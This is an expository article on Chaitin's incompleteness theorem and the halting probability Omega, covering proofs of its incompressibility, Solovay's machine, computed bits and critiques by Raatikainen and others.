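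Chaitin later restated the result in terms of programs. He calls a program elegant if no smaller program in the same language has the same output. Every output has at least one elegant program, but Chaitin proves that a system can't prove a program elegant if it is much larger than the smallest program that lists the system's theorems. The proof is nearly the same. A routine lists the theorems until it reaches one stating that some program P, larger than the list-making program and the routine together, is elegant. It then runs P and outputs whatever P outputs. The combination is smaller than P and has the same output, so P is not elegant. Proving that P is elegant amounts to proving that the complexity of its output equals the length of P, so this is the first theorem in a slightly different form.

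Chaitin applies this result to science. He thinks of a theory as a program that calculates observations, and of the best theory as an elegant one. According to the astrophysicist John Barrow, whom he cites, physicists who found the simplest possible theory of everything could never be sure it was the simplest. This follows only if the theory is larger than the axioms we use to study it. Chaitin says his methods work best for objects of high complexity, and the rules Stephen Wolfram has searched in the hope of finding such a theory are very simple.

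For the system F in the example, a proof that a string of more than 10,024 bits is incompressible would have to show that K(x) is at least 10,015, which F can't do. So F can prove that only finitely many strings are incompressible, although more than 99.9% of the strings of every length are. If F is Peano arithmetic, it can prove this percentage, since the counting argument is elementary. It can therefore prove that nearly all 20,000-bit strings are incompressible, but not that any particular one is.

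### Whether an incompressible string has a reason

Chaitin's theorem does not supply a specific unprovable sentence the way Gödel's method does. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* explains that an algorithm can compute a suitable bound L from a system's axioms, but no single algorithm can produce, for every such system, a string x for which "K(x) > L" is both true and unprovable.

Coin tosses can almost certainly produce a true but unprovable statement. Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013), in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, consider tossing a coin n times and taking as a new axiom that the resulting string x has complexity at least n − 1,000. With 20,000 tosses, the axiom is that K(x) is at least 19,000, which the system F above can't prove. By the counting argument, the chance that the axiom is false is less than 2<sup>−1000</sup>, far smaller than the chance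 of an unnoticed mistake in a published proof.

But this support comes from how the string was produced. "K(x) is at least 19,000" is a statement about x alone, and its truth would be the same if someone had found x in a book. A fairly short program prints the first 20,000 binary digits of pi, which look as random as the coin tosses. Tossing a coin does not make a string incompressible either. As Chaitin (1975) pointed out in *Scientific American*, 20 tosses produce a series with an obvious pattern exactly as often as any other particular series. The tosses are evidence that x is a typical string, and typical strings are incompressible. A string with a fixed mathematical definition, such as the opening digits of Omega, was not produced by coin tosses, so this evidence is not available for it.

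In his 1974 paper, Chaitin shows that proving a particular n-bit string to be random takes about n bits of axioms. We can always take the statement itself as an axiom, but that axiom is no simpler than what it is supposed to support, so the string does badly on Chaitin's own test.

A single axiom would be enough to prove that every incompressible string of 1,000 bits is incompressible, and there are more than 10<sup>301</sup> of those. Fewer than 2<sup>990</sup> programs are shorter than 990 bits, so 990 bits are enough to write down how many of them eventually stop. If all these programs were run side by side until that many had stopped, the rest would never stop. Given the number as an axiom, Peano arithmetic could therefore prove which strings none of the programs print. These truths are far from independent of one another, since proving all of them takes about 1,000 bits of axioms, roughly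 the same as proving one. However, the axiom doesn't help much, because nobody knows how to find the number without first settling which programs stop. Unlike the principle behind Goodstein's theorem, it therefore has no independent support.

The counting argument explains why incompressible strings are common. For a string produced by coin tosses, one could say that nothing more needs explaining, just as nobody asks why a particular lottery ticket failed to win. But the argument applies equally to the rare compressible strings, so it doesn't explain why x in particular is incompressible. That depends on a long list of separate facts, one for each shorter program, that the program either never stops or prints something else. The statement that x is incompressible therefore has a reason if a probability estimate counts as one, but it has no reason simpler than itself that anyone could come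 to know.

Bienvenu and colleagues also show that a coin-toss axiom is very unlikely to help prove a statement S chosen in advance, such as the Gödel sentence G, if Peano arithmetic can't already prove it. The probability that the axiom leads to a proof of S is no greater than the probability that the axiom is false. Peano arithmetic proves that at most a tiny share of strings would give a false axiom. If a larger share gave axioms that each led to S, at least one of those axioms would have to be true, and S would follow without any coin tosses. By contrast, adding the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom does make G provable.

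Random axioms may still give short proofs of theorems that otherwise have only very long ones, though every theorem they reliably prove was provable without them. The argument that eliminates the coin tosses has to combine the proofs for all the possible strings, which makes the resulting proof exponentially longer. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that some such lengthening is unavoidable unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which few researchers expect.

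### What the bound measures

Chaitin took his theorem to show that the number of bits in a system's axioms measures its power, and that the bound L reflects that power. In a passage that Raatikainen quotes, he compares axioms and theorems to weights and holds that ten pounds of axioms can't yield a twenty-pound theorem. The logician Martin Davis called the theorem "a dramatic extension of Gödel's incompleteness result" in 1978, and *Random sequences, incompleteness and information* (2025) still describes it in those terms.

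According to Raatikainen, the logician Michiel van Lambalgen objected in 1989 that infinitely many ever stronger systems between Peano arithmetic and set theory share the same smallest possible L. He added that nobody knew whether set theory had a larger L than Peano arithmetic, or even how to find out.

Raatikainen argues that the last question has no definite answer, because it depends on how one numbers programs. He lists all possible machines in some order and takes the complexity of x to be the position of the first machine that outputs x, which is program length on a different scale. He then shows how to reorder the list so that L becomes zero for any chosen system F. He moves one machine to the front, and the machines that stood before it each move back one place. This machine searches F for a proof that some string has complexity greater than zero in the new order, and prints that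 string. A standard theorem about self-referential programs guarantees that such a machine exists. If its search succeeded, the string it printed would have complexity zero, because the machine is first in the list, contradicting the proof. So F proves no such statement. If F is the set theory ZFC, then L is also zero for every weaker sound system, down to Robinson arithmetic.

The opposite trick makes L as large as we like. Raatikainen puts a machine that prints the axioms of F at position 1, followed by an enormous block of machines that obviously do nothing. The first machine that prints the string "1" comes after the block, so F can prove that this string has an enormous complexity, although F's own axioms have complexity 1.

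Raatikainen grants that these orderings are bizarre but denies that any ordering is the natural one. Part of the dependence on language is harmless. An interpreter of 50,000 bits can shift L by at most 50,000 for any system that can prove that the interpreter works. But that shift may be larger than the difference in L between two systems, so L can't rank Peano arithmetic against set theory in a way that holds for every language.

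He also explains where L comes from. To prove that the complexity of x is greater than e, F has to rule out that machine e prints x. Raatikainen concludes that if machine e never stops but F can't prove this, F can't prove that any string has complexity greater than e, so L is the position of the first such machine. This is slightly too simple, because F may be unable to prove that a machine runs forever but able to prove that it would print only the number 7, in which case F can rule it out for every other string. F reaches its limit only when, for every string, there is some machine up to that point in the ordering that F can't rule out. Bienvenu and colleagues describe a single program that is enough to cause this. As far as Peano arithmetic can prove, the program might behave exactly like any other program, so it might print any string. Raatikainen's point still holds, since the positions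 of such machines still depend on the ordering.

His other examples don't need strange orderings. They compare Robinson arithmetic, which is very weak, with second-order arithmetic, which he considers more than enough for ordinary mathematics. He adds to Robinson arithmetic a finite list of true statements that certain machines never stop, chosen so that L becomes the same for both systems. Adding one more such statement makes the weak system's L larger than the strong one's, although the weak system still proves hardly any mathematics. Complicated axioms can also be weak. An enormous, irregular list of equations such as 5 = 5 and 812 = 812 takes many bits to write down, but they all follow from the short axiom that everything equals itself.

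Raatikainen traces the mistake to the number Chaitin's proof provides, 10,014 in the example above. The proof shows that this bound is sufficient, but people mistook it for the smallest bound that works. He argues that no such method could always find the smallest bound, because it would then solve the halting problem. Chaitin replied to him by e-mail, and Raatikainen (2001), in *Chaitin*, a post to the foundations of mathematics mailing list, called the reply "at odds with the facts of recursive function theory".

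These criticisms don't affect the theorem, and half of Chaitin's reading survives them: in a fixed language, a system with few bits of axioms can certify only strings of low complexity. But a system with many bits of axioms may be unable to certify more, and we can infer little from a low L about what else a system can prove.

Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, try to rescue the broader principle that the theorems of a system can't be much more complex than the system itself. They accept that this is false for K, because Peano arithmetic proves that n + 1 = 1 + n for every n, and the complexity of these equations grows without limit. They note that Chaitin had seen this too. They instead subtract the length of a sentence from its complexity. An equation about a huge number has high complexity but is also long, so the difference stays low. They prove that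 this difference hardly depends on how sentences are coded as bits, and that a given system can't prove any sentence for which it exceeds a certain limit.

This result is weak because hardly any sentences are above the limit. Calude and Jürgensen observe that theorems have a low difference because they are well-formed formulas, but false and unprovable sentences are well-formed too. Grammar rules out most strings, so a program can always describe a long sentence in fewer symbols than the sentence contains, and the saving grows with length. Only finitely many sentences of any kind can therefore exceed a given limit, so a high difference can't explain why infinitely many truths are unprovable.

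They also conclude that the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable falls to zero as n grows. This can't be right if we count only well-formed sentences. Every sentence of the form "0 = 0 or S" is provable, and there are as many of these of length n as there are sentences a few symbols shorter. Their share of the true sentences could fall to zero only if the number of sentences grew faster than exponentially with length, which is impossible with a finite alphabet.

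Bienvenu and colleagues found a case in which Chaitin's reading is nearly correct. Take the strings of n bits in alphabetical order and let r be the first incompressible one. With the axiom that r is incompressible, Peano arithmetic can run all the shorter programs until every string before r has appeared. If this takes t steps, any program much shorter than r that is still running after t steps will never stop. If it did stop later, its running time would tell us how long to wait for all the strings before r to appear, which would give a short program for r. So the axiom settles whether each of these programs stops. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, such an axiom proves it once n is large enough, because a short program can search for a counterexample. Peano arithmetic with this axiom also cannot prove that any string has a complexity more than a constant above n, so in this family of systems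 L and the power of the axioms do rise together.

However, this depends on choosing the right string. Bienvenu and colleagues show that for any statement Peano arithmetic can't prove, one can add axioms certifying all but one in 1,024 of the strings of every length as incompressible and still be unable to prove the statement. Two axioms of the same length, each asserting that a string of n bits is incompressible, can therefore differ greatly in power.

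Porter (2021) concludes in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* that a defence of Chaitin drawing on these results also fails. He suggests reading the theorem instead as a consequence of using a strong definition of randomness. We can easily check that a string has about as many 1s as 0s, but K(x) is high only if x has no pattern that any program could exploit. With a definition that demanding, we lose the ability to certify that a string meets it.

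## The halting probability Omega and why its bits cannot be derived

A formal system can prove only finitely many particular strings incompressible, although nearly all strings are. Omega has a one-line definition, and a short proof shows that every initial block of its binary digits is incompressible up to a fixed constant. A formal system can therefore determine only finitely many of these digits.

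### The definition

Suppose a computer reads a program one bit at a time, and we toss a coin for each bit until the program is complete. Omega is the probability that the computer eventually stops. Chaitin (2006), in *The Halting Probability Omega*, gives the formula

Ω = Σ 2<sup>−|p|</sup>, added up over all programs p that halt,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. A three-bit program comes up with probability 1/8, so it contributes 1/8 if it halts and nothing if it doesn't.

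The formula gives a probability only if the programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. Otherwise the sum could be infinite. If every string of bits were a program that halts, the two one-bit strings would contribute 1/2 each, the four two-bit strings 1/4 each, and so on, so every length would add 1 to the total. A self-delimiting machine has to determine where a program ends from the program's own bits, without a blank space to mark the end.

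With this restriction the total is at most 1, a fact known as the Kraft inequality. An endless series of coin tosses begins with a given program p with probability 2<sup>−|p|</sup>. No series can begin with two different programs, since the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. The probabilities therefore add up to at most 1.

A self-delimiting program that prints a string also has to encode where the string ends. For a patternless string of n bits, this takes roughly log<sub>2</sub> n extra bits. From here on, K(x) means the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for x, so K(x) can be slightly greater than the length of x.

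The machine must also be universal, meaning it has an interpreter of fixed length for every other self-delimiting machine. Many machines meet this condition, and each has its own halting probability. "Omega" therefore names a family of numbers, and a statement about a particular digit makes sense only for a particular machine.

### A toy machine

Suppose a machine has only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, none of which is the beginning of another. If only 0 and 110 halt, Omega is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, which is 0.101 in binary.

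Someone who knows that Omega is 0.101 in binary, but not which programs halt, can find out by running all four side by side. Eventually 0 and 110 will both have halted, and their contributions add up to 5/8, which equals Omega. If 10 also halted, the total would rise to 7/8, and if 111 halted, it would rise to 3/4. Both totals are more than Omega, so neither program ever halts, which waiting alone could not have shown.

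A universal machine has infinitely many programs, and its Omega has infinitely many binary digits. Suppose we know the first n digits, which form the number Ω<sub>n</sub>. Omega lies between Ω<sub>n</sub> and Ω<sub>n</sub> + 2<sup>−n</sup>. It can't equal either one because both are rational, and a computer could calculate a rational Omega to any accuracy and use it to solve the halting problem.

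We run all programs side by side, starting a new one in each round and giving every unfinished one another step. Whenever a program stops, we add its contribution to a running total. The total climbs towards Omega, so it eventually passes Ω<sub>n</sub>. From then on, the programs that have yet to stop can together add less than 2<sup>−n</sup>. A program of n bits or fewer would add at least 2<sup>−n</sup>, so any that is still running will never stop. The first n bits of Omega are therefore enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt.

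The number of programs shorter than 990 bits that eventually stop is enough to determine which of them stop. Omega's digits provide this information for programs of every size, with no redundant bits. Chaitin contrasts Omega with a number whose Nth digit records whether the Nth program halts. No computer can calculate that number either, but its first N digits are highly compressible, because they can be recovered from a count of the halting programs among the first N, which is only about log<sub>2</sub> N bits long.

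Goldbach's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis are each true if and only if a certain program, which searches for a counterexample, runs forever. Enough bits of Omega would therefore settle both. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2017) reports that Cristian Calude and others designed a machine and calculated that the first 7,780 bits of its Omega would settle the Riemann hypothesis. Knowing the bits would be no practical help. To use the first n bits, which give the number Ω<sub>n</sub>, one would have to run programs until the total probability of those that have halted passes Ω<sub>n</sub>, and the time this takes grows faster than any computable function of n.

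### Why the bits are incompressible

Suppose a program q prints the first n bits of Omega. We put a fixed routine of c bits in front of it. The routine runs q, and then runs all programs side by side until the total passes Ω<sub>n</sub>. At that point every program of up to n bits that will ever stop has stopped, so the routine can list all their outputs. It then prints the first string not on the list.

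No program of n bits or fewer outputs this string, so the routine and q together are longer than n bits, and q is longer than n − c bits. The routine is the same for every n, so c is constant and K(Ω<sub>n</sub>) is greater than n − c for all n.

Chaitin calculated c for a machine that runs a version of the programming language Lisp. *The Limits of Mathematics*, a set of course notes, gives the value as 1,883, so no program of 8,117 bits or fewer prints the first 10,000 bits of Omega on that machine.

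An infinite sequence is algorithmically random if its opening blocks satisfy such a bound for some fixed c. If we used ordinary programs, no sequence would meet this definition. Given any sequence, we could read its first k bits as a number m, using a numbered list of all strings, and take the next m bits as data for a program. The length of the data gives m, and m gives the first k bits, so a program only a constant longer than m bits would print the first k + m bits. Since k can be as large as we like, no fixed c would work. Self-delimiting programs rule out this trick because their length adds no information beyond what their bits encode.

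Other definitions of randomness identify the same sequences as random. The definition by Per Martin-Löf requires a sequence to pass every statistical test of a broad, computable kind. Calude, Dinneen and Shu, in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, credit Claus-Peter Schnorr and Robert Solovay with independently proving that this is equivalent to incompressibility. A third definition requires that no effective betting strategy can win unlimited money by predicting the digits one after another.

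The proof that Omega is random is short and elementary, and Peano arithmetic can formalize it. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that the first million bits of Omega, whatever they are, have no program shorter than a million bits minus c. This is a stronger guarantee than we have for a string of coin tosses, which is only very likely to be incompressible. Yet by Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove the same bound for any million-bit string written out in full, provided that its limit L is anywhere near the 10,014 of the earlier example. The two results are compatible because Peano arithmetic can't prove which string the first million bits of Omega are.

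### How many bits a formal system can determine

A formal system T determines a bit of Omega if it proves, for some particular n, that the nth bit is 0 or that it is 1. *A Version of Ω for which ZFC cannot Predict a Single Bit* (Solovay, 1999) gives an exact statement of Chaitin's theorem. If the shortest program that specifies which arithmetical statements T proves has length N, then T can determine at most N + C bits of Omega, where C depends only on the machine used to define Omega.

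T must contain Peano arithmetic and must be 1-consistent, which means that it proves no false statement of the form "there is a number such that...", where the property in question can be checked by computation. Gödel's own argument needed this assumption too. T is then right about every bit it determines. The nth bit of Omega is 1 if and only if the nth bit of the running total is 1 at arbitrarily late stages. If T falsely proved that the nth bit of Omega is 1, there would be a last stage at which the running total's nth bit was 1, and T would prove the false statement that there is a later one.

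The proof of the bound took a hundred pages in Chaitin's 1987 monograph. He later replaced it with a short argument in the style of Berry's paradox, which goes roughly as follows. A d-bit routine, followed by the N-bit program that specifies T, lists the theorems of T and counts the bits of Omega that they determine. It stops when the count reaches N + c + d, where c is the constant from the proof that Omega is incompressible.

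Suppose T has supplied N + c + d bits of Omega, and let n be the furthest position among them. We append the other n − (N + c + d) of the first n bits to the end of the program, and the routine fills them into the gaps and prints all n bits. The whole program has d + N + n − (N + c + d) = n − c bits, which is too short to print the first n bits of Omega. T therefore never supplies N + c + d bits.

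In the version of the notes where c is 1,883, Chaitin's total constant is 2,933. Solovay cites a later version with a different Lisp machine, where the total is 15,328. Any program that lists the theorems of ZFC gives an upper limit on N, so we can compute a valid bound, though in general not the best one. The exact value of N is hard to find, and Calude and colleagues say that we can't compute the bound for this reason.

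The theorem limits how many bits of Omega can be derived, wherever they are. Chaitin says that it takes an N-bit program to calculate any N bits of Omega, not just the first N. This is true only if the program must also give the bits' positions. Omega is random, so it contains a run of a thousand 0s somewhere. A tiny program can print a thousand 0s, but it takes about a thousand bits to say where such a run is.

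Chaitin published the theorem in 1975. *Optimal asymptotic bounds on the oracle use in computations from Chaitin's Omega* (2016) also credits Muchnik with an independent proof. Barmpalias agrees with Peter Gács that the result follows from Leonid Levin's work on randomness.

### A machine for which ZFC determines no bits

The theorem doesn't rule out that ZFC can determine thousands of bits, but Solovay constructed a universal machine U for which ZFC can't determine even one, assuming that ZFC is 1-consistent. He started from a standard universal machine V. If the input begins with 0, U runs V on the rest, which is enough to make U universal. If the input begins with 1, U searches the theorems of ZFC for one that gives the value of some bit of U's own Omega. U can refer to itself in this way because of a standard theorem about self-referential programs. If the search succeeds, U uses the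 inputs that begin with 1 to give that bit the other value.

Suppose the search finds a theorem that the first bit of Omega is 0. On the input 1, U waits until the running total of the contributions from its halting programs is greater than 0, and then halts. This one-bit program contributes 1/2, which makes Omega greater than 1/2, so its first bit is 1, contrary to the theorem.

Now suppose the theorem instead states that the first bit is 1. On the input 1, U waits until the total is greater than 1/2. The programs that begin with 0 together contribute at most 1/2, so U waits forever, and the first bit is 0.

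A theorem that predicts a later bit, with n bits before it, also fails. Each string t of n bits is a possible value of those earlier bits. On the input 1 followed by t, U waits until the running total begins with t followed by the predicted bit, and then stops. Stopping adds 2<sup>−(n+1)</sup> to the total, which pushes it out of the range of numbers that begin with those bits. If the prediction were true, the running total would eventually enter that range for the correct t and could never leave it, but U would push it out.

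So any theorem of this kind would be false, and a 1-consistent system never proves a false one. ZFC therefore determines no bit of this Omega, so U's search never ends and U never halts on an input beginning with 1. The Omega of U is then half that of V, and its first bit is 0. Calude notes in *Chaitin Ω Numbers, Solovay Machines, and Gödel Incompleteness* that "the first bit is 0" is a true statement that ZFC can't prove. If we add the axiom that ZFC is 1-consistent, we can prove it.

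Calude extended the construction to all Omegas. Every Omega is also the halting probability of a universal machine for which ZFC can determine at most the 1s before the first 0. ZFC can always determine those 1s in principle. If Omega is greater than 1/2, the running total will eventually pass 1/2, and ZFC can reproduce the calculation to prove that the first bit is 1. No finite calculation of this kind shows that a bit is 0, because programs that haven't stopped yet might still raise the total. For a machine of this type with an Omega between 3/4 and 7/8, ZFC can determine the first two bits, 11, and no others.

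### Sixty-four bits of one Omega

Calude and colleagues calculated the first 64 bits of Omega for a different machine, adapted from one of Chaitin's. The adapted machine's programs consist of seven-bit characters. They generated every possible program of up to 84 bits, ran each for up to 100 instructions, and proved that none of those still running would ever halt. The shortest program they know of that halts after more than 100 instructions is 399 bits long.

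About 3.2 million programs of up to 84 bits halt. There is one of 7 bits, one of 14, three of 21 and eight of 28, and the digits of Omega, in groups of seven, begin with the binary numbers 1, 1, 3 and 8:

0000001 0000001 0000011 0001000 0110100 0111111 0010111 0111010 0001000 0

Fifty programs have 35 bits, but the fifth group is the binary number 52, because longer programs add enough to carry 2 into it. In the same way, programs of more than 84 bits could change digits that seem settled. To know how a program affects Omega, we need to know whether it halts and also find an upper bound on what all longer programs can add.

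Calude and colleagues did this by counting the ways in which a program of 84 bits or fewer could continue. They found that all longer programs together add less than 2<sup>−68</sup>. Only the first 64 digits of their total are certain, because the 65th to 68th are 0111 and adding a 1 in the last place would turn them into 1000. They describe the method as essentially impossible to scale up, because it needs a proof for every looping program.

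An earlier version of the calculation used a machine that could imitate every other machine, but not by adding a fixed number of bits to the other machine's programs. Chaitin pointed out that the imitating machine's halting probability was therefore not an Omega.

This result is consistent with Solovay's. The calculated Omega is less than 1/2, so by Calude's theorem some other machine has the same halting probability, but ZFC can't determine even the first bit when we define the number using that machine. ZFC therefore can't prove that the two machines have the same Omega. Which bits ZFC can determine depends on how we describe the number, not only on the number itself.

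### Which numbers are Omegas

Every Omega is algorithmically random, yet a computer can approximate it from below by listing ever larger fractions that converge to it. The running total provides such a list. The computer cannot calculate how close each fraction is to Omega, because it could then calculate Omega's digits. Any number between 0 and 1 that has both properties is the Omega of some universal machine.

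*Relativizing Chaitin's Halting Probability* credits several people with this theorem. Solovay showed in the 1970s that Omega is complete, meaning that we can turn any good approximation of Omega from below into a good approximation of any other number that a computer can approximate from below. Calude, Peter Hertling, Bakhadyr Khoussainov and Yongge Wang then proved that every complete number is an Omega. Antonín Kučera and Theodore Slaman completed the proof by showing that every random number that a computer can approximate from below is complete.

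Omegas are also the hardest to approximate of the numbers that a computer can approximate from below. Barmpalias reports that for any such number that is not an Omega, the remaining error of any approximation from below eventually becomes negligible compared with the error for Omega. Omegas are unusual among random numbers in having a computable approximation at all. There are only countably many programs, so a number whose digits come from endless coin tosses almost certainly has none.

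We can construct a universal machine whose Omega starts with any chosen finite block of binary digits. Calude takes a universal machine and makes a new one that reads a 0 and then behaves like the old machine. This puts a 0 in front of the old Omega's digits. If the new machine also halts on the one-bit program 1, the added digit is 1 instead. Repeating this builds the block one digit at a time.

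### Omega in equations about whole numbers

An exponential Diophantine equation combines whole numbers and variables by addition, multiplication and exponentiation, and only non-negative whole numbers count as solutions. In 1987 Chaitin constructed such an equation with a parameter k. It has finitely many solutions if the kth bit of Omega is 0 and infinitely many if it is 1. As described in *The Limits of Mathematics*, the equation is 1.7 million characters long and has about 26,000 variables.

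Its construction relies on a theorem that Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson proved in 1961 and Yuri Matiyasevich later sharpened. For any property of numbers that a computer can check, there is an exponential Diophantine equation that has exactly one solution when the property holds and none when it doesn't. A computer can check whether the kth bit of the running total is 1 after t steps, so there is such an equation for this property, with parameters k and t.

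Chaitin then treated t as another unknown. The kth bit of the running total may change many times, but it eventually settles at the kth bit of Omega. The equation has a solution for every t from some point on if the bit settles at 1, and for only finitely many t if it settles at 0.

There can't be a simpler equation that has a solution exactly when the kth bit is 1. If there were, we could recover the first n bits of Omega from the number of k up to n for which the equation has a solution. We would search until we had found solutions for that many values of k, and the remaining bits would all be 0. That number takes only about log<sub>2</sub> n bits to write down, which contradicts the incompressibility of Omega.

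*On the existence of a new family of Diophantine equations for Ω*, by Toby Ord and Tien Kieu (2003), gives another form, in which the number of solutions is odd if the kth bit of Omega is 1 and even if it is 0. This is possible because the kth bit is 1 exactly when the running total reaches an odd number of positive multiples of 1/2<sup>k</sup>. For the toy machine, whose Omega is 5/8, the total reaches one multiple of 1/2 (1/2 itself, but not 2/2), two multiples of 1/4 and five multiples of 1/8, so the first three bits are 1, 0 and 1. If the total reaches a given multiple, a computer will eventually detect it, so the theorem about equations applies.

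Barmpalias considers these equations unsurprising, given what mathematicians already knew about turning computations into equations. In *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, Chaitin uses them to answer readers who doubt that real numbers with infinitely many digits exist, because the equations turn the bits into facts about whole numbers alone. The limit on provable bits also applies to these facts, so for all but finitely many values of k, ZFC can't prove whether Chaitin's equation has finitely or infinitely many solutions.

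## Whether the bits of Omega are true for no reason

Chaitin's critics accept his theorem that a formal system determines only finitely many bits of Omega, but they dispute his conclusion from it, which he has worded in two ways. Chaitin (2001), in *Paradoxes of Randomness*, told a lecture audience that some mathematical facts are "true for no reason, they're true by accident". He is more careful in *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics*, where he writes that nobody can deduce the bits from "axioms or principles that are simpler than they are". Chaitin (2015), in *An Algorithmic God*, uses both wordings in consecutive sentences, saying that the bits are "true for no reason" and that they have their values "for no reason simpler than themselves".

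Chaitin has to add a premise to get from the careful wording to the bold one, namely that a reason as long as the fact it explains is no reason at all. In *Doing Mathematics Differently*, Chaitin (2016) compares giving such a reason to covering a ten-dollar debt with another ten-dollar debt.

He takes a reason for a mathematical fact to be a derivation of it from something simpler. Since no theory much smaller than N bits yields N bits of Omega, he concludes that the bits of Omega hold for no reason. The statement about N bits is a theorem, but it is less clear that a reason has to be simpler than what it explains, or that a limit on N bits together implies anything about each bit.

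According to Koskensilta, Torkel Franzén complained that "true for a reason" has no clear meaning in mathematics. The careful wording partly answers this complaint by specifying what would count as a reason. The phrase "true by accident" doesn't answer it, because it suggests that nothing accounts for the fact.

### Whether a reason must be simpler than the fact

Chaitin takes his standard from a passage in Leibniz's *Discourse on Metaphysics*. Leibniz imagines someone jotting down points at random on a sheet of paper, and observes that some regular curve passes through all of them in the order the person drew them. Since every set of points fits some rule, Chaitin infers that a rule explains the points only if it is simpler than they are.

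This is a good account of what makes a scientific law informative, but Leibniz doesn't suggest that things would happen for no reason in a world with complicated rules. He holds that nothing completely irregular ever happens, and that anything following a very complex rule only seems irregular. He praises God for choosing the simplest rules with the richest results.

Raatikainen objects that if the reason for a truth must be simpler than the truth itself, then some truths trivially have no reason, and we don't need Omega to show it. Many simple and beautiful theorems would be among these truths, and he finds it "preposterous" to call them true for no reason. For example, the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares fits on one short line even in formal notation, while the axioms of Peano arithmetic, from which we can prove it, take several.

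Chaitin could reply that mathematicians don't adopt axioms for the sake of one theorem. He describes axioms as compressing the results of many calculations, so the axioms should be compared with everything they yield. A few lines of axioms give the four-squares theorem, the infinity of primes and endlessly many other results, so all of these have a reason. The bits of Omega still have none, because a theory that yields N of them must be about N bits long. But this reply changes his claim, because "true for no reason" now describes a large collection of facts, and it no longer makes sense to ask whether one bit has a reason.

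Chaitin's standard is also strict in requiring a theory to reproduce its data exactly, without approximations or probabilities. The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* objects that his notion of an acceptable description is too restricted. Omega illustrates the objection, because we can prove a good deal about its digits as a whole. In the long run half of them are 0s, each of the four two-digit blocks makes up a quarter of all such blocks, and so on for longer blocks. A physicist with laws like these for a coin would say she had a theory of the coin, although it wouldn't predict the next toss.

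### Provable in some system

In several places Chaitin says that in mathematics the reason for a truth is its proof. Raatikainen replies that this conflates provability in general, whatever that may be, with derivability in one particular system. Every true sentence about a digit of Omega is provable in some system, and Chaitin's work doesn't show that any such sentence is absolutely unprovable. If we insist on one system, Gödel's theorem already gives us truths that the system can't prove, so Omega isn't needed.

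ZFC can't determine any bit of Omega for Solovay's machine. It can't prove that the first bit is 0, but we can prove this by assuming that ZFC is 1-consistent, which is only slightly stronger than assuming that it is consistent. So a bit that ZFC can't determine may still have a short and convincing reason.

Still, Raatikainen's choice between provability in one system and provability in general leaves something out. Chaitin's theorem applies to every system and limits how many bits of Omega each can prove, based on the length of its axioms. If mathematicians eventually write down a trillion bits of true axioms, on whatever grounds they like, they will be able to derive at most a trillion bits of Omega, plus a constant. Gödel's theorem gives no such limit. One short axiom, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic, can settle infinitely many sentences that were previously undecidable.

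The philosopher Jeffrey Ketland called the result "rather neat" in *Re: Chaitin* (2001), a post to the same mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. He saw it as strengthening the older theorem that no formal system can correctly give all the values of a function that no computer can calculate.

Therefore, if mathematicians only ever accept finitely many axioms, there will always be infinitely many bits of Omega that they can't derive. But Chaitin's theorem doesn't identify any bit that they will never derive. Each bit can be derived in some sound system, and the theorem doesn't rule out that people will come to accept that system's axioms. Koskensilta likewise writes that Chaitin's work doesn't show whether some truths have no proof from principles that mathematicians will accept.

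### One bit and many bits

In his 2001 lecture, Chaitin claimed that the bits of Omega are so delicately balanced that we can't do better than toss a coin. But Calude and colleagues calculated the first 64 bits for one machine, and a person tossing a coin would get all of those right about once in 18 quintillion attempts. In his *Scientific American* article, Chaitin writes more accurately that a computer can calculate some digits of Omega, and that the limit applies to programs significantly shorter than the block of digits they print.

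Incompressibility is a property of long blocks. Programs that print a single 0 or a single 1 are both very short, and one of them prints the bit we want. If we applied Chaitin's standard, that a theory must be smaller than what it explains, to the answer alone, even 2 + 2 = 4 would be true for no reason, because the answer to any yes-or-no question is one bit and hardly any theory is smaller than that.

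A better way to defend the claim for single bits is to measure the whole sentence, including the bit's position. There are 2<sup>999</sup> positions whose numbers have exactly 1,000 binary digits. To derive the bits at these positions, we can add to Peano arithmetic one true axiom of at most 900 bits. There are fewer than 2<sup>901</sup> such axioms. By Chaitin's theorem, Peano arithmetic with any one of them determines at most 900 + c bits of Omega, where c is a constant, and for his Lisp machines a total of 2<sup>20</sup> bits, about a million, is a generous allowance. All these axioms together therefore determine the bits at fewer than 2<sup>921</sup> positions, which is less than one in 10<sup>23</sup> of the positions of this size. For nearly every such position, no true axiom of 900 bits or fewer is enough to derive the bit.

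So the careful wording holds for most single bits, at least when we allow Peano arithmetic as background. But the sentence "the kth bit of Omega is 1" is long mainly because it has to specify k, which takes about 1,000 bits for most numbers of that size. The question already specifies k, so the answer adds only one bit.

The length of the sentence also can't fully explain why a bit's value is unprovable, because ZFC can't determine even the first bit of Omega for Solovay's machine.

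### The choice of machine

Chaitin has always said that the digits of Omega depend on the programming language. Raatikainen (2000), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*, uses this dependence against him. Take any formal system F and give the one-bit code 0 to the program that lists F's theorems, which never stops. Then give the codes 10, 110, 1110 and so on to a long series of programs that F can prove will stop, and code all other programs after that. The series contributes 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, which comes very close to 1/2. Omega is then 0.4999... in decimal, with as many 9s as we like. In binary, its digits after the point are a 0 followed by a long run of 1s, and F can prove that all of these are correct although its complexity is one bit.

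Raatikainen goes too far in concluding that there is no real connection between the complexity of a system and the number of digits it can determine. Chaitin's limit is the complexity of the system plus a constant that depends on the machine, and on Raatikainen's machine the constant is at least as large as the run of 1s. Past that run, each further bit still requires about one more bit of complexity in the system. Raatikainen's example does refute the version without a constant, which Chaitin often uses in popular writing. In *An Algorithmic God*, for instance, Chaitin states that an N-bit theory determines at most N bits.

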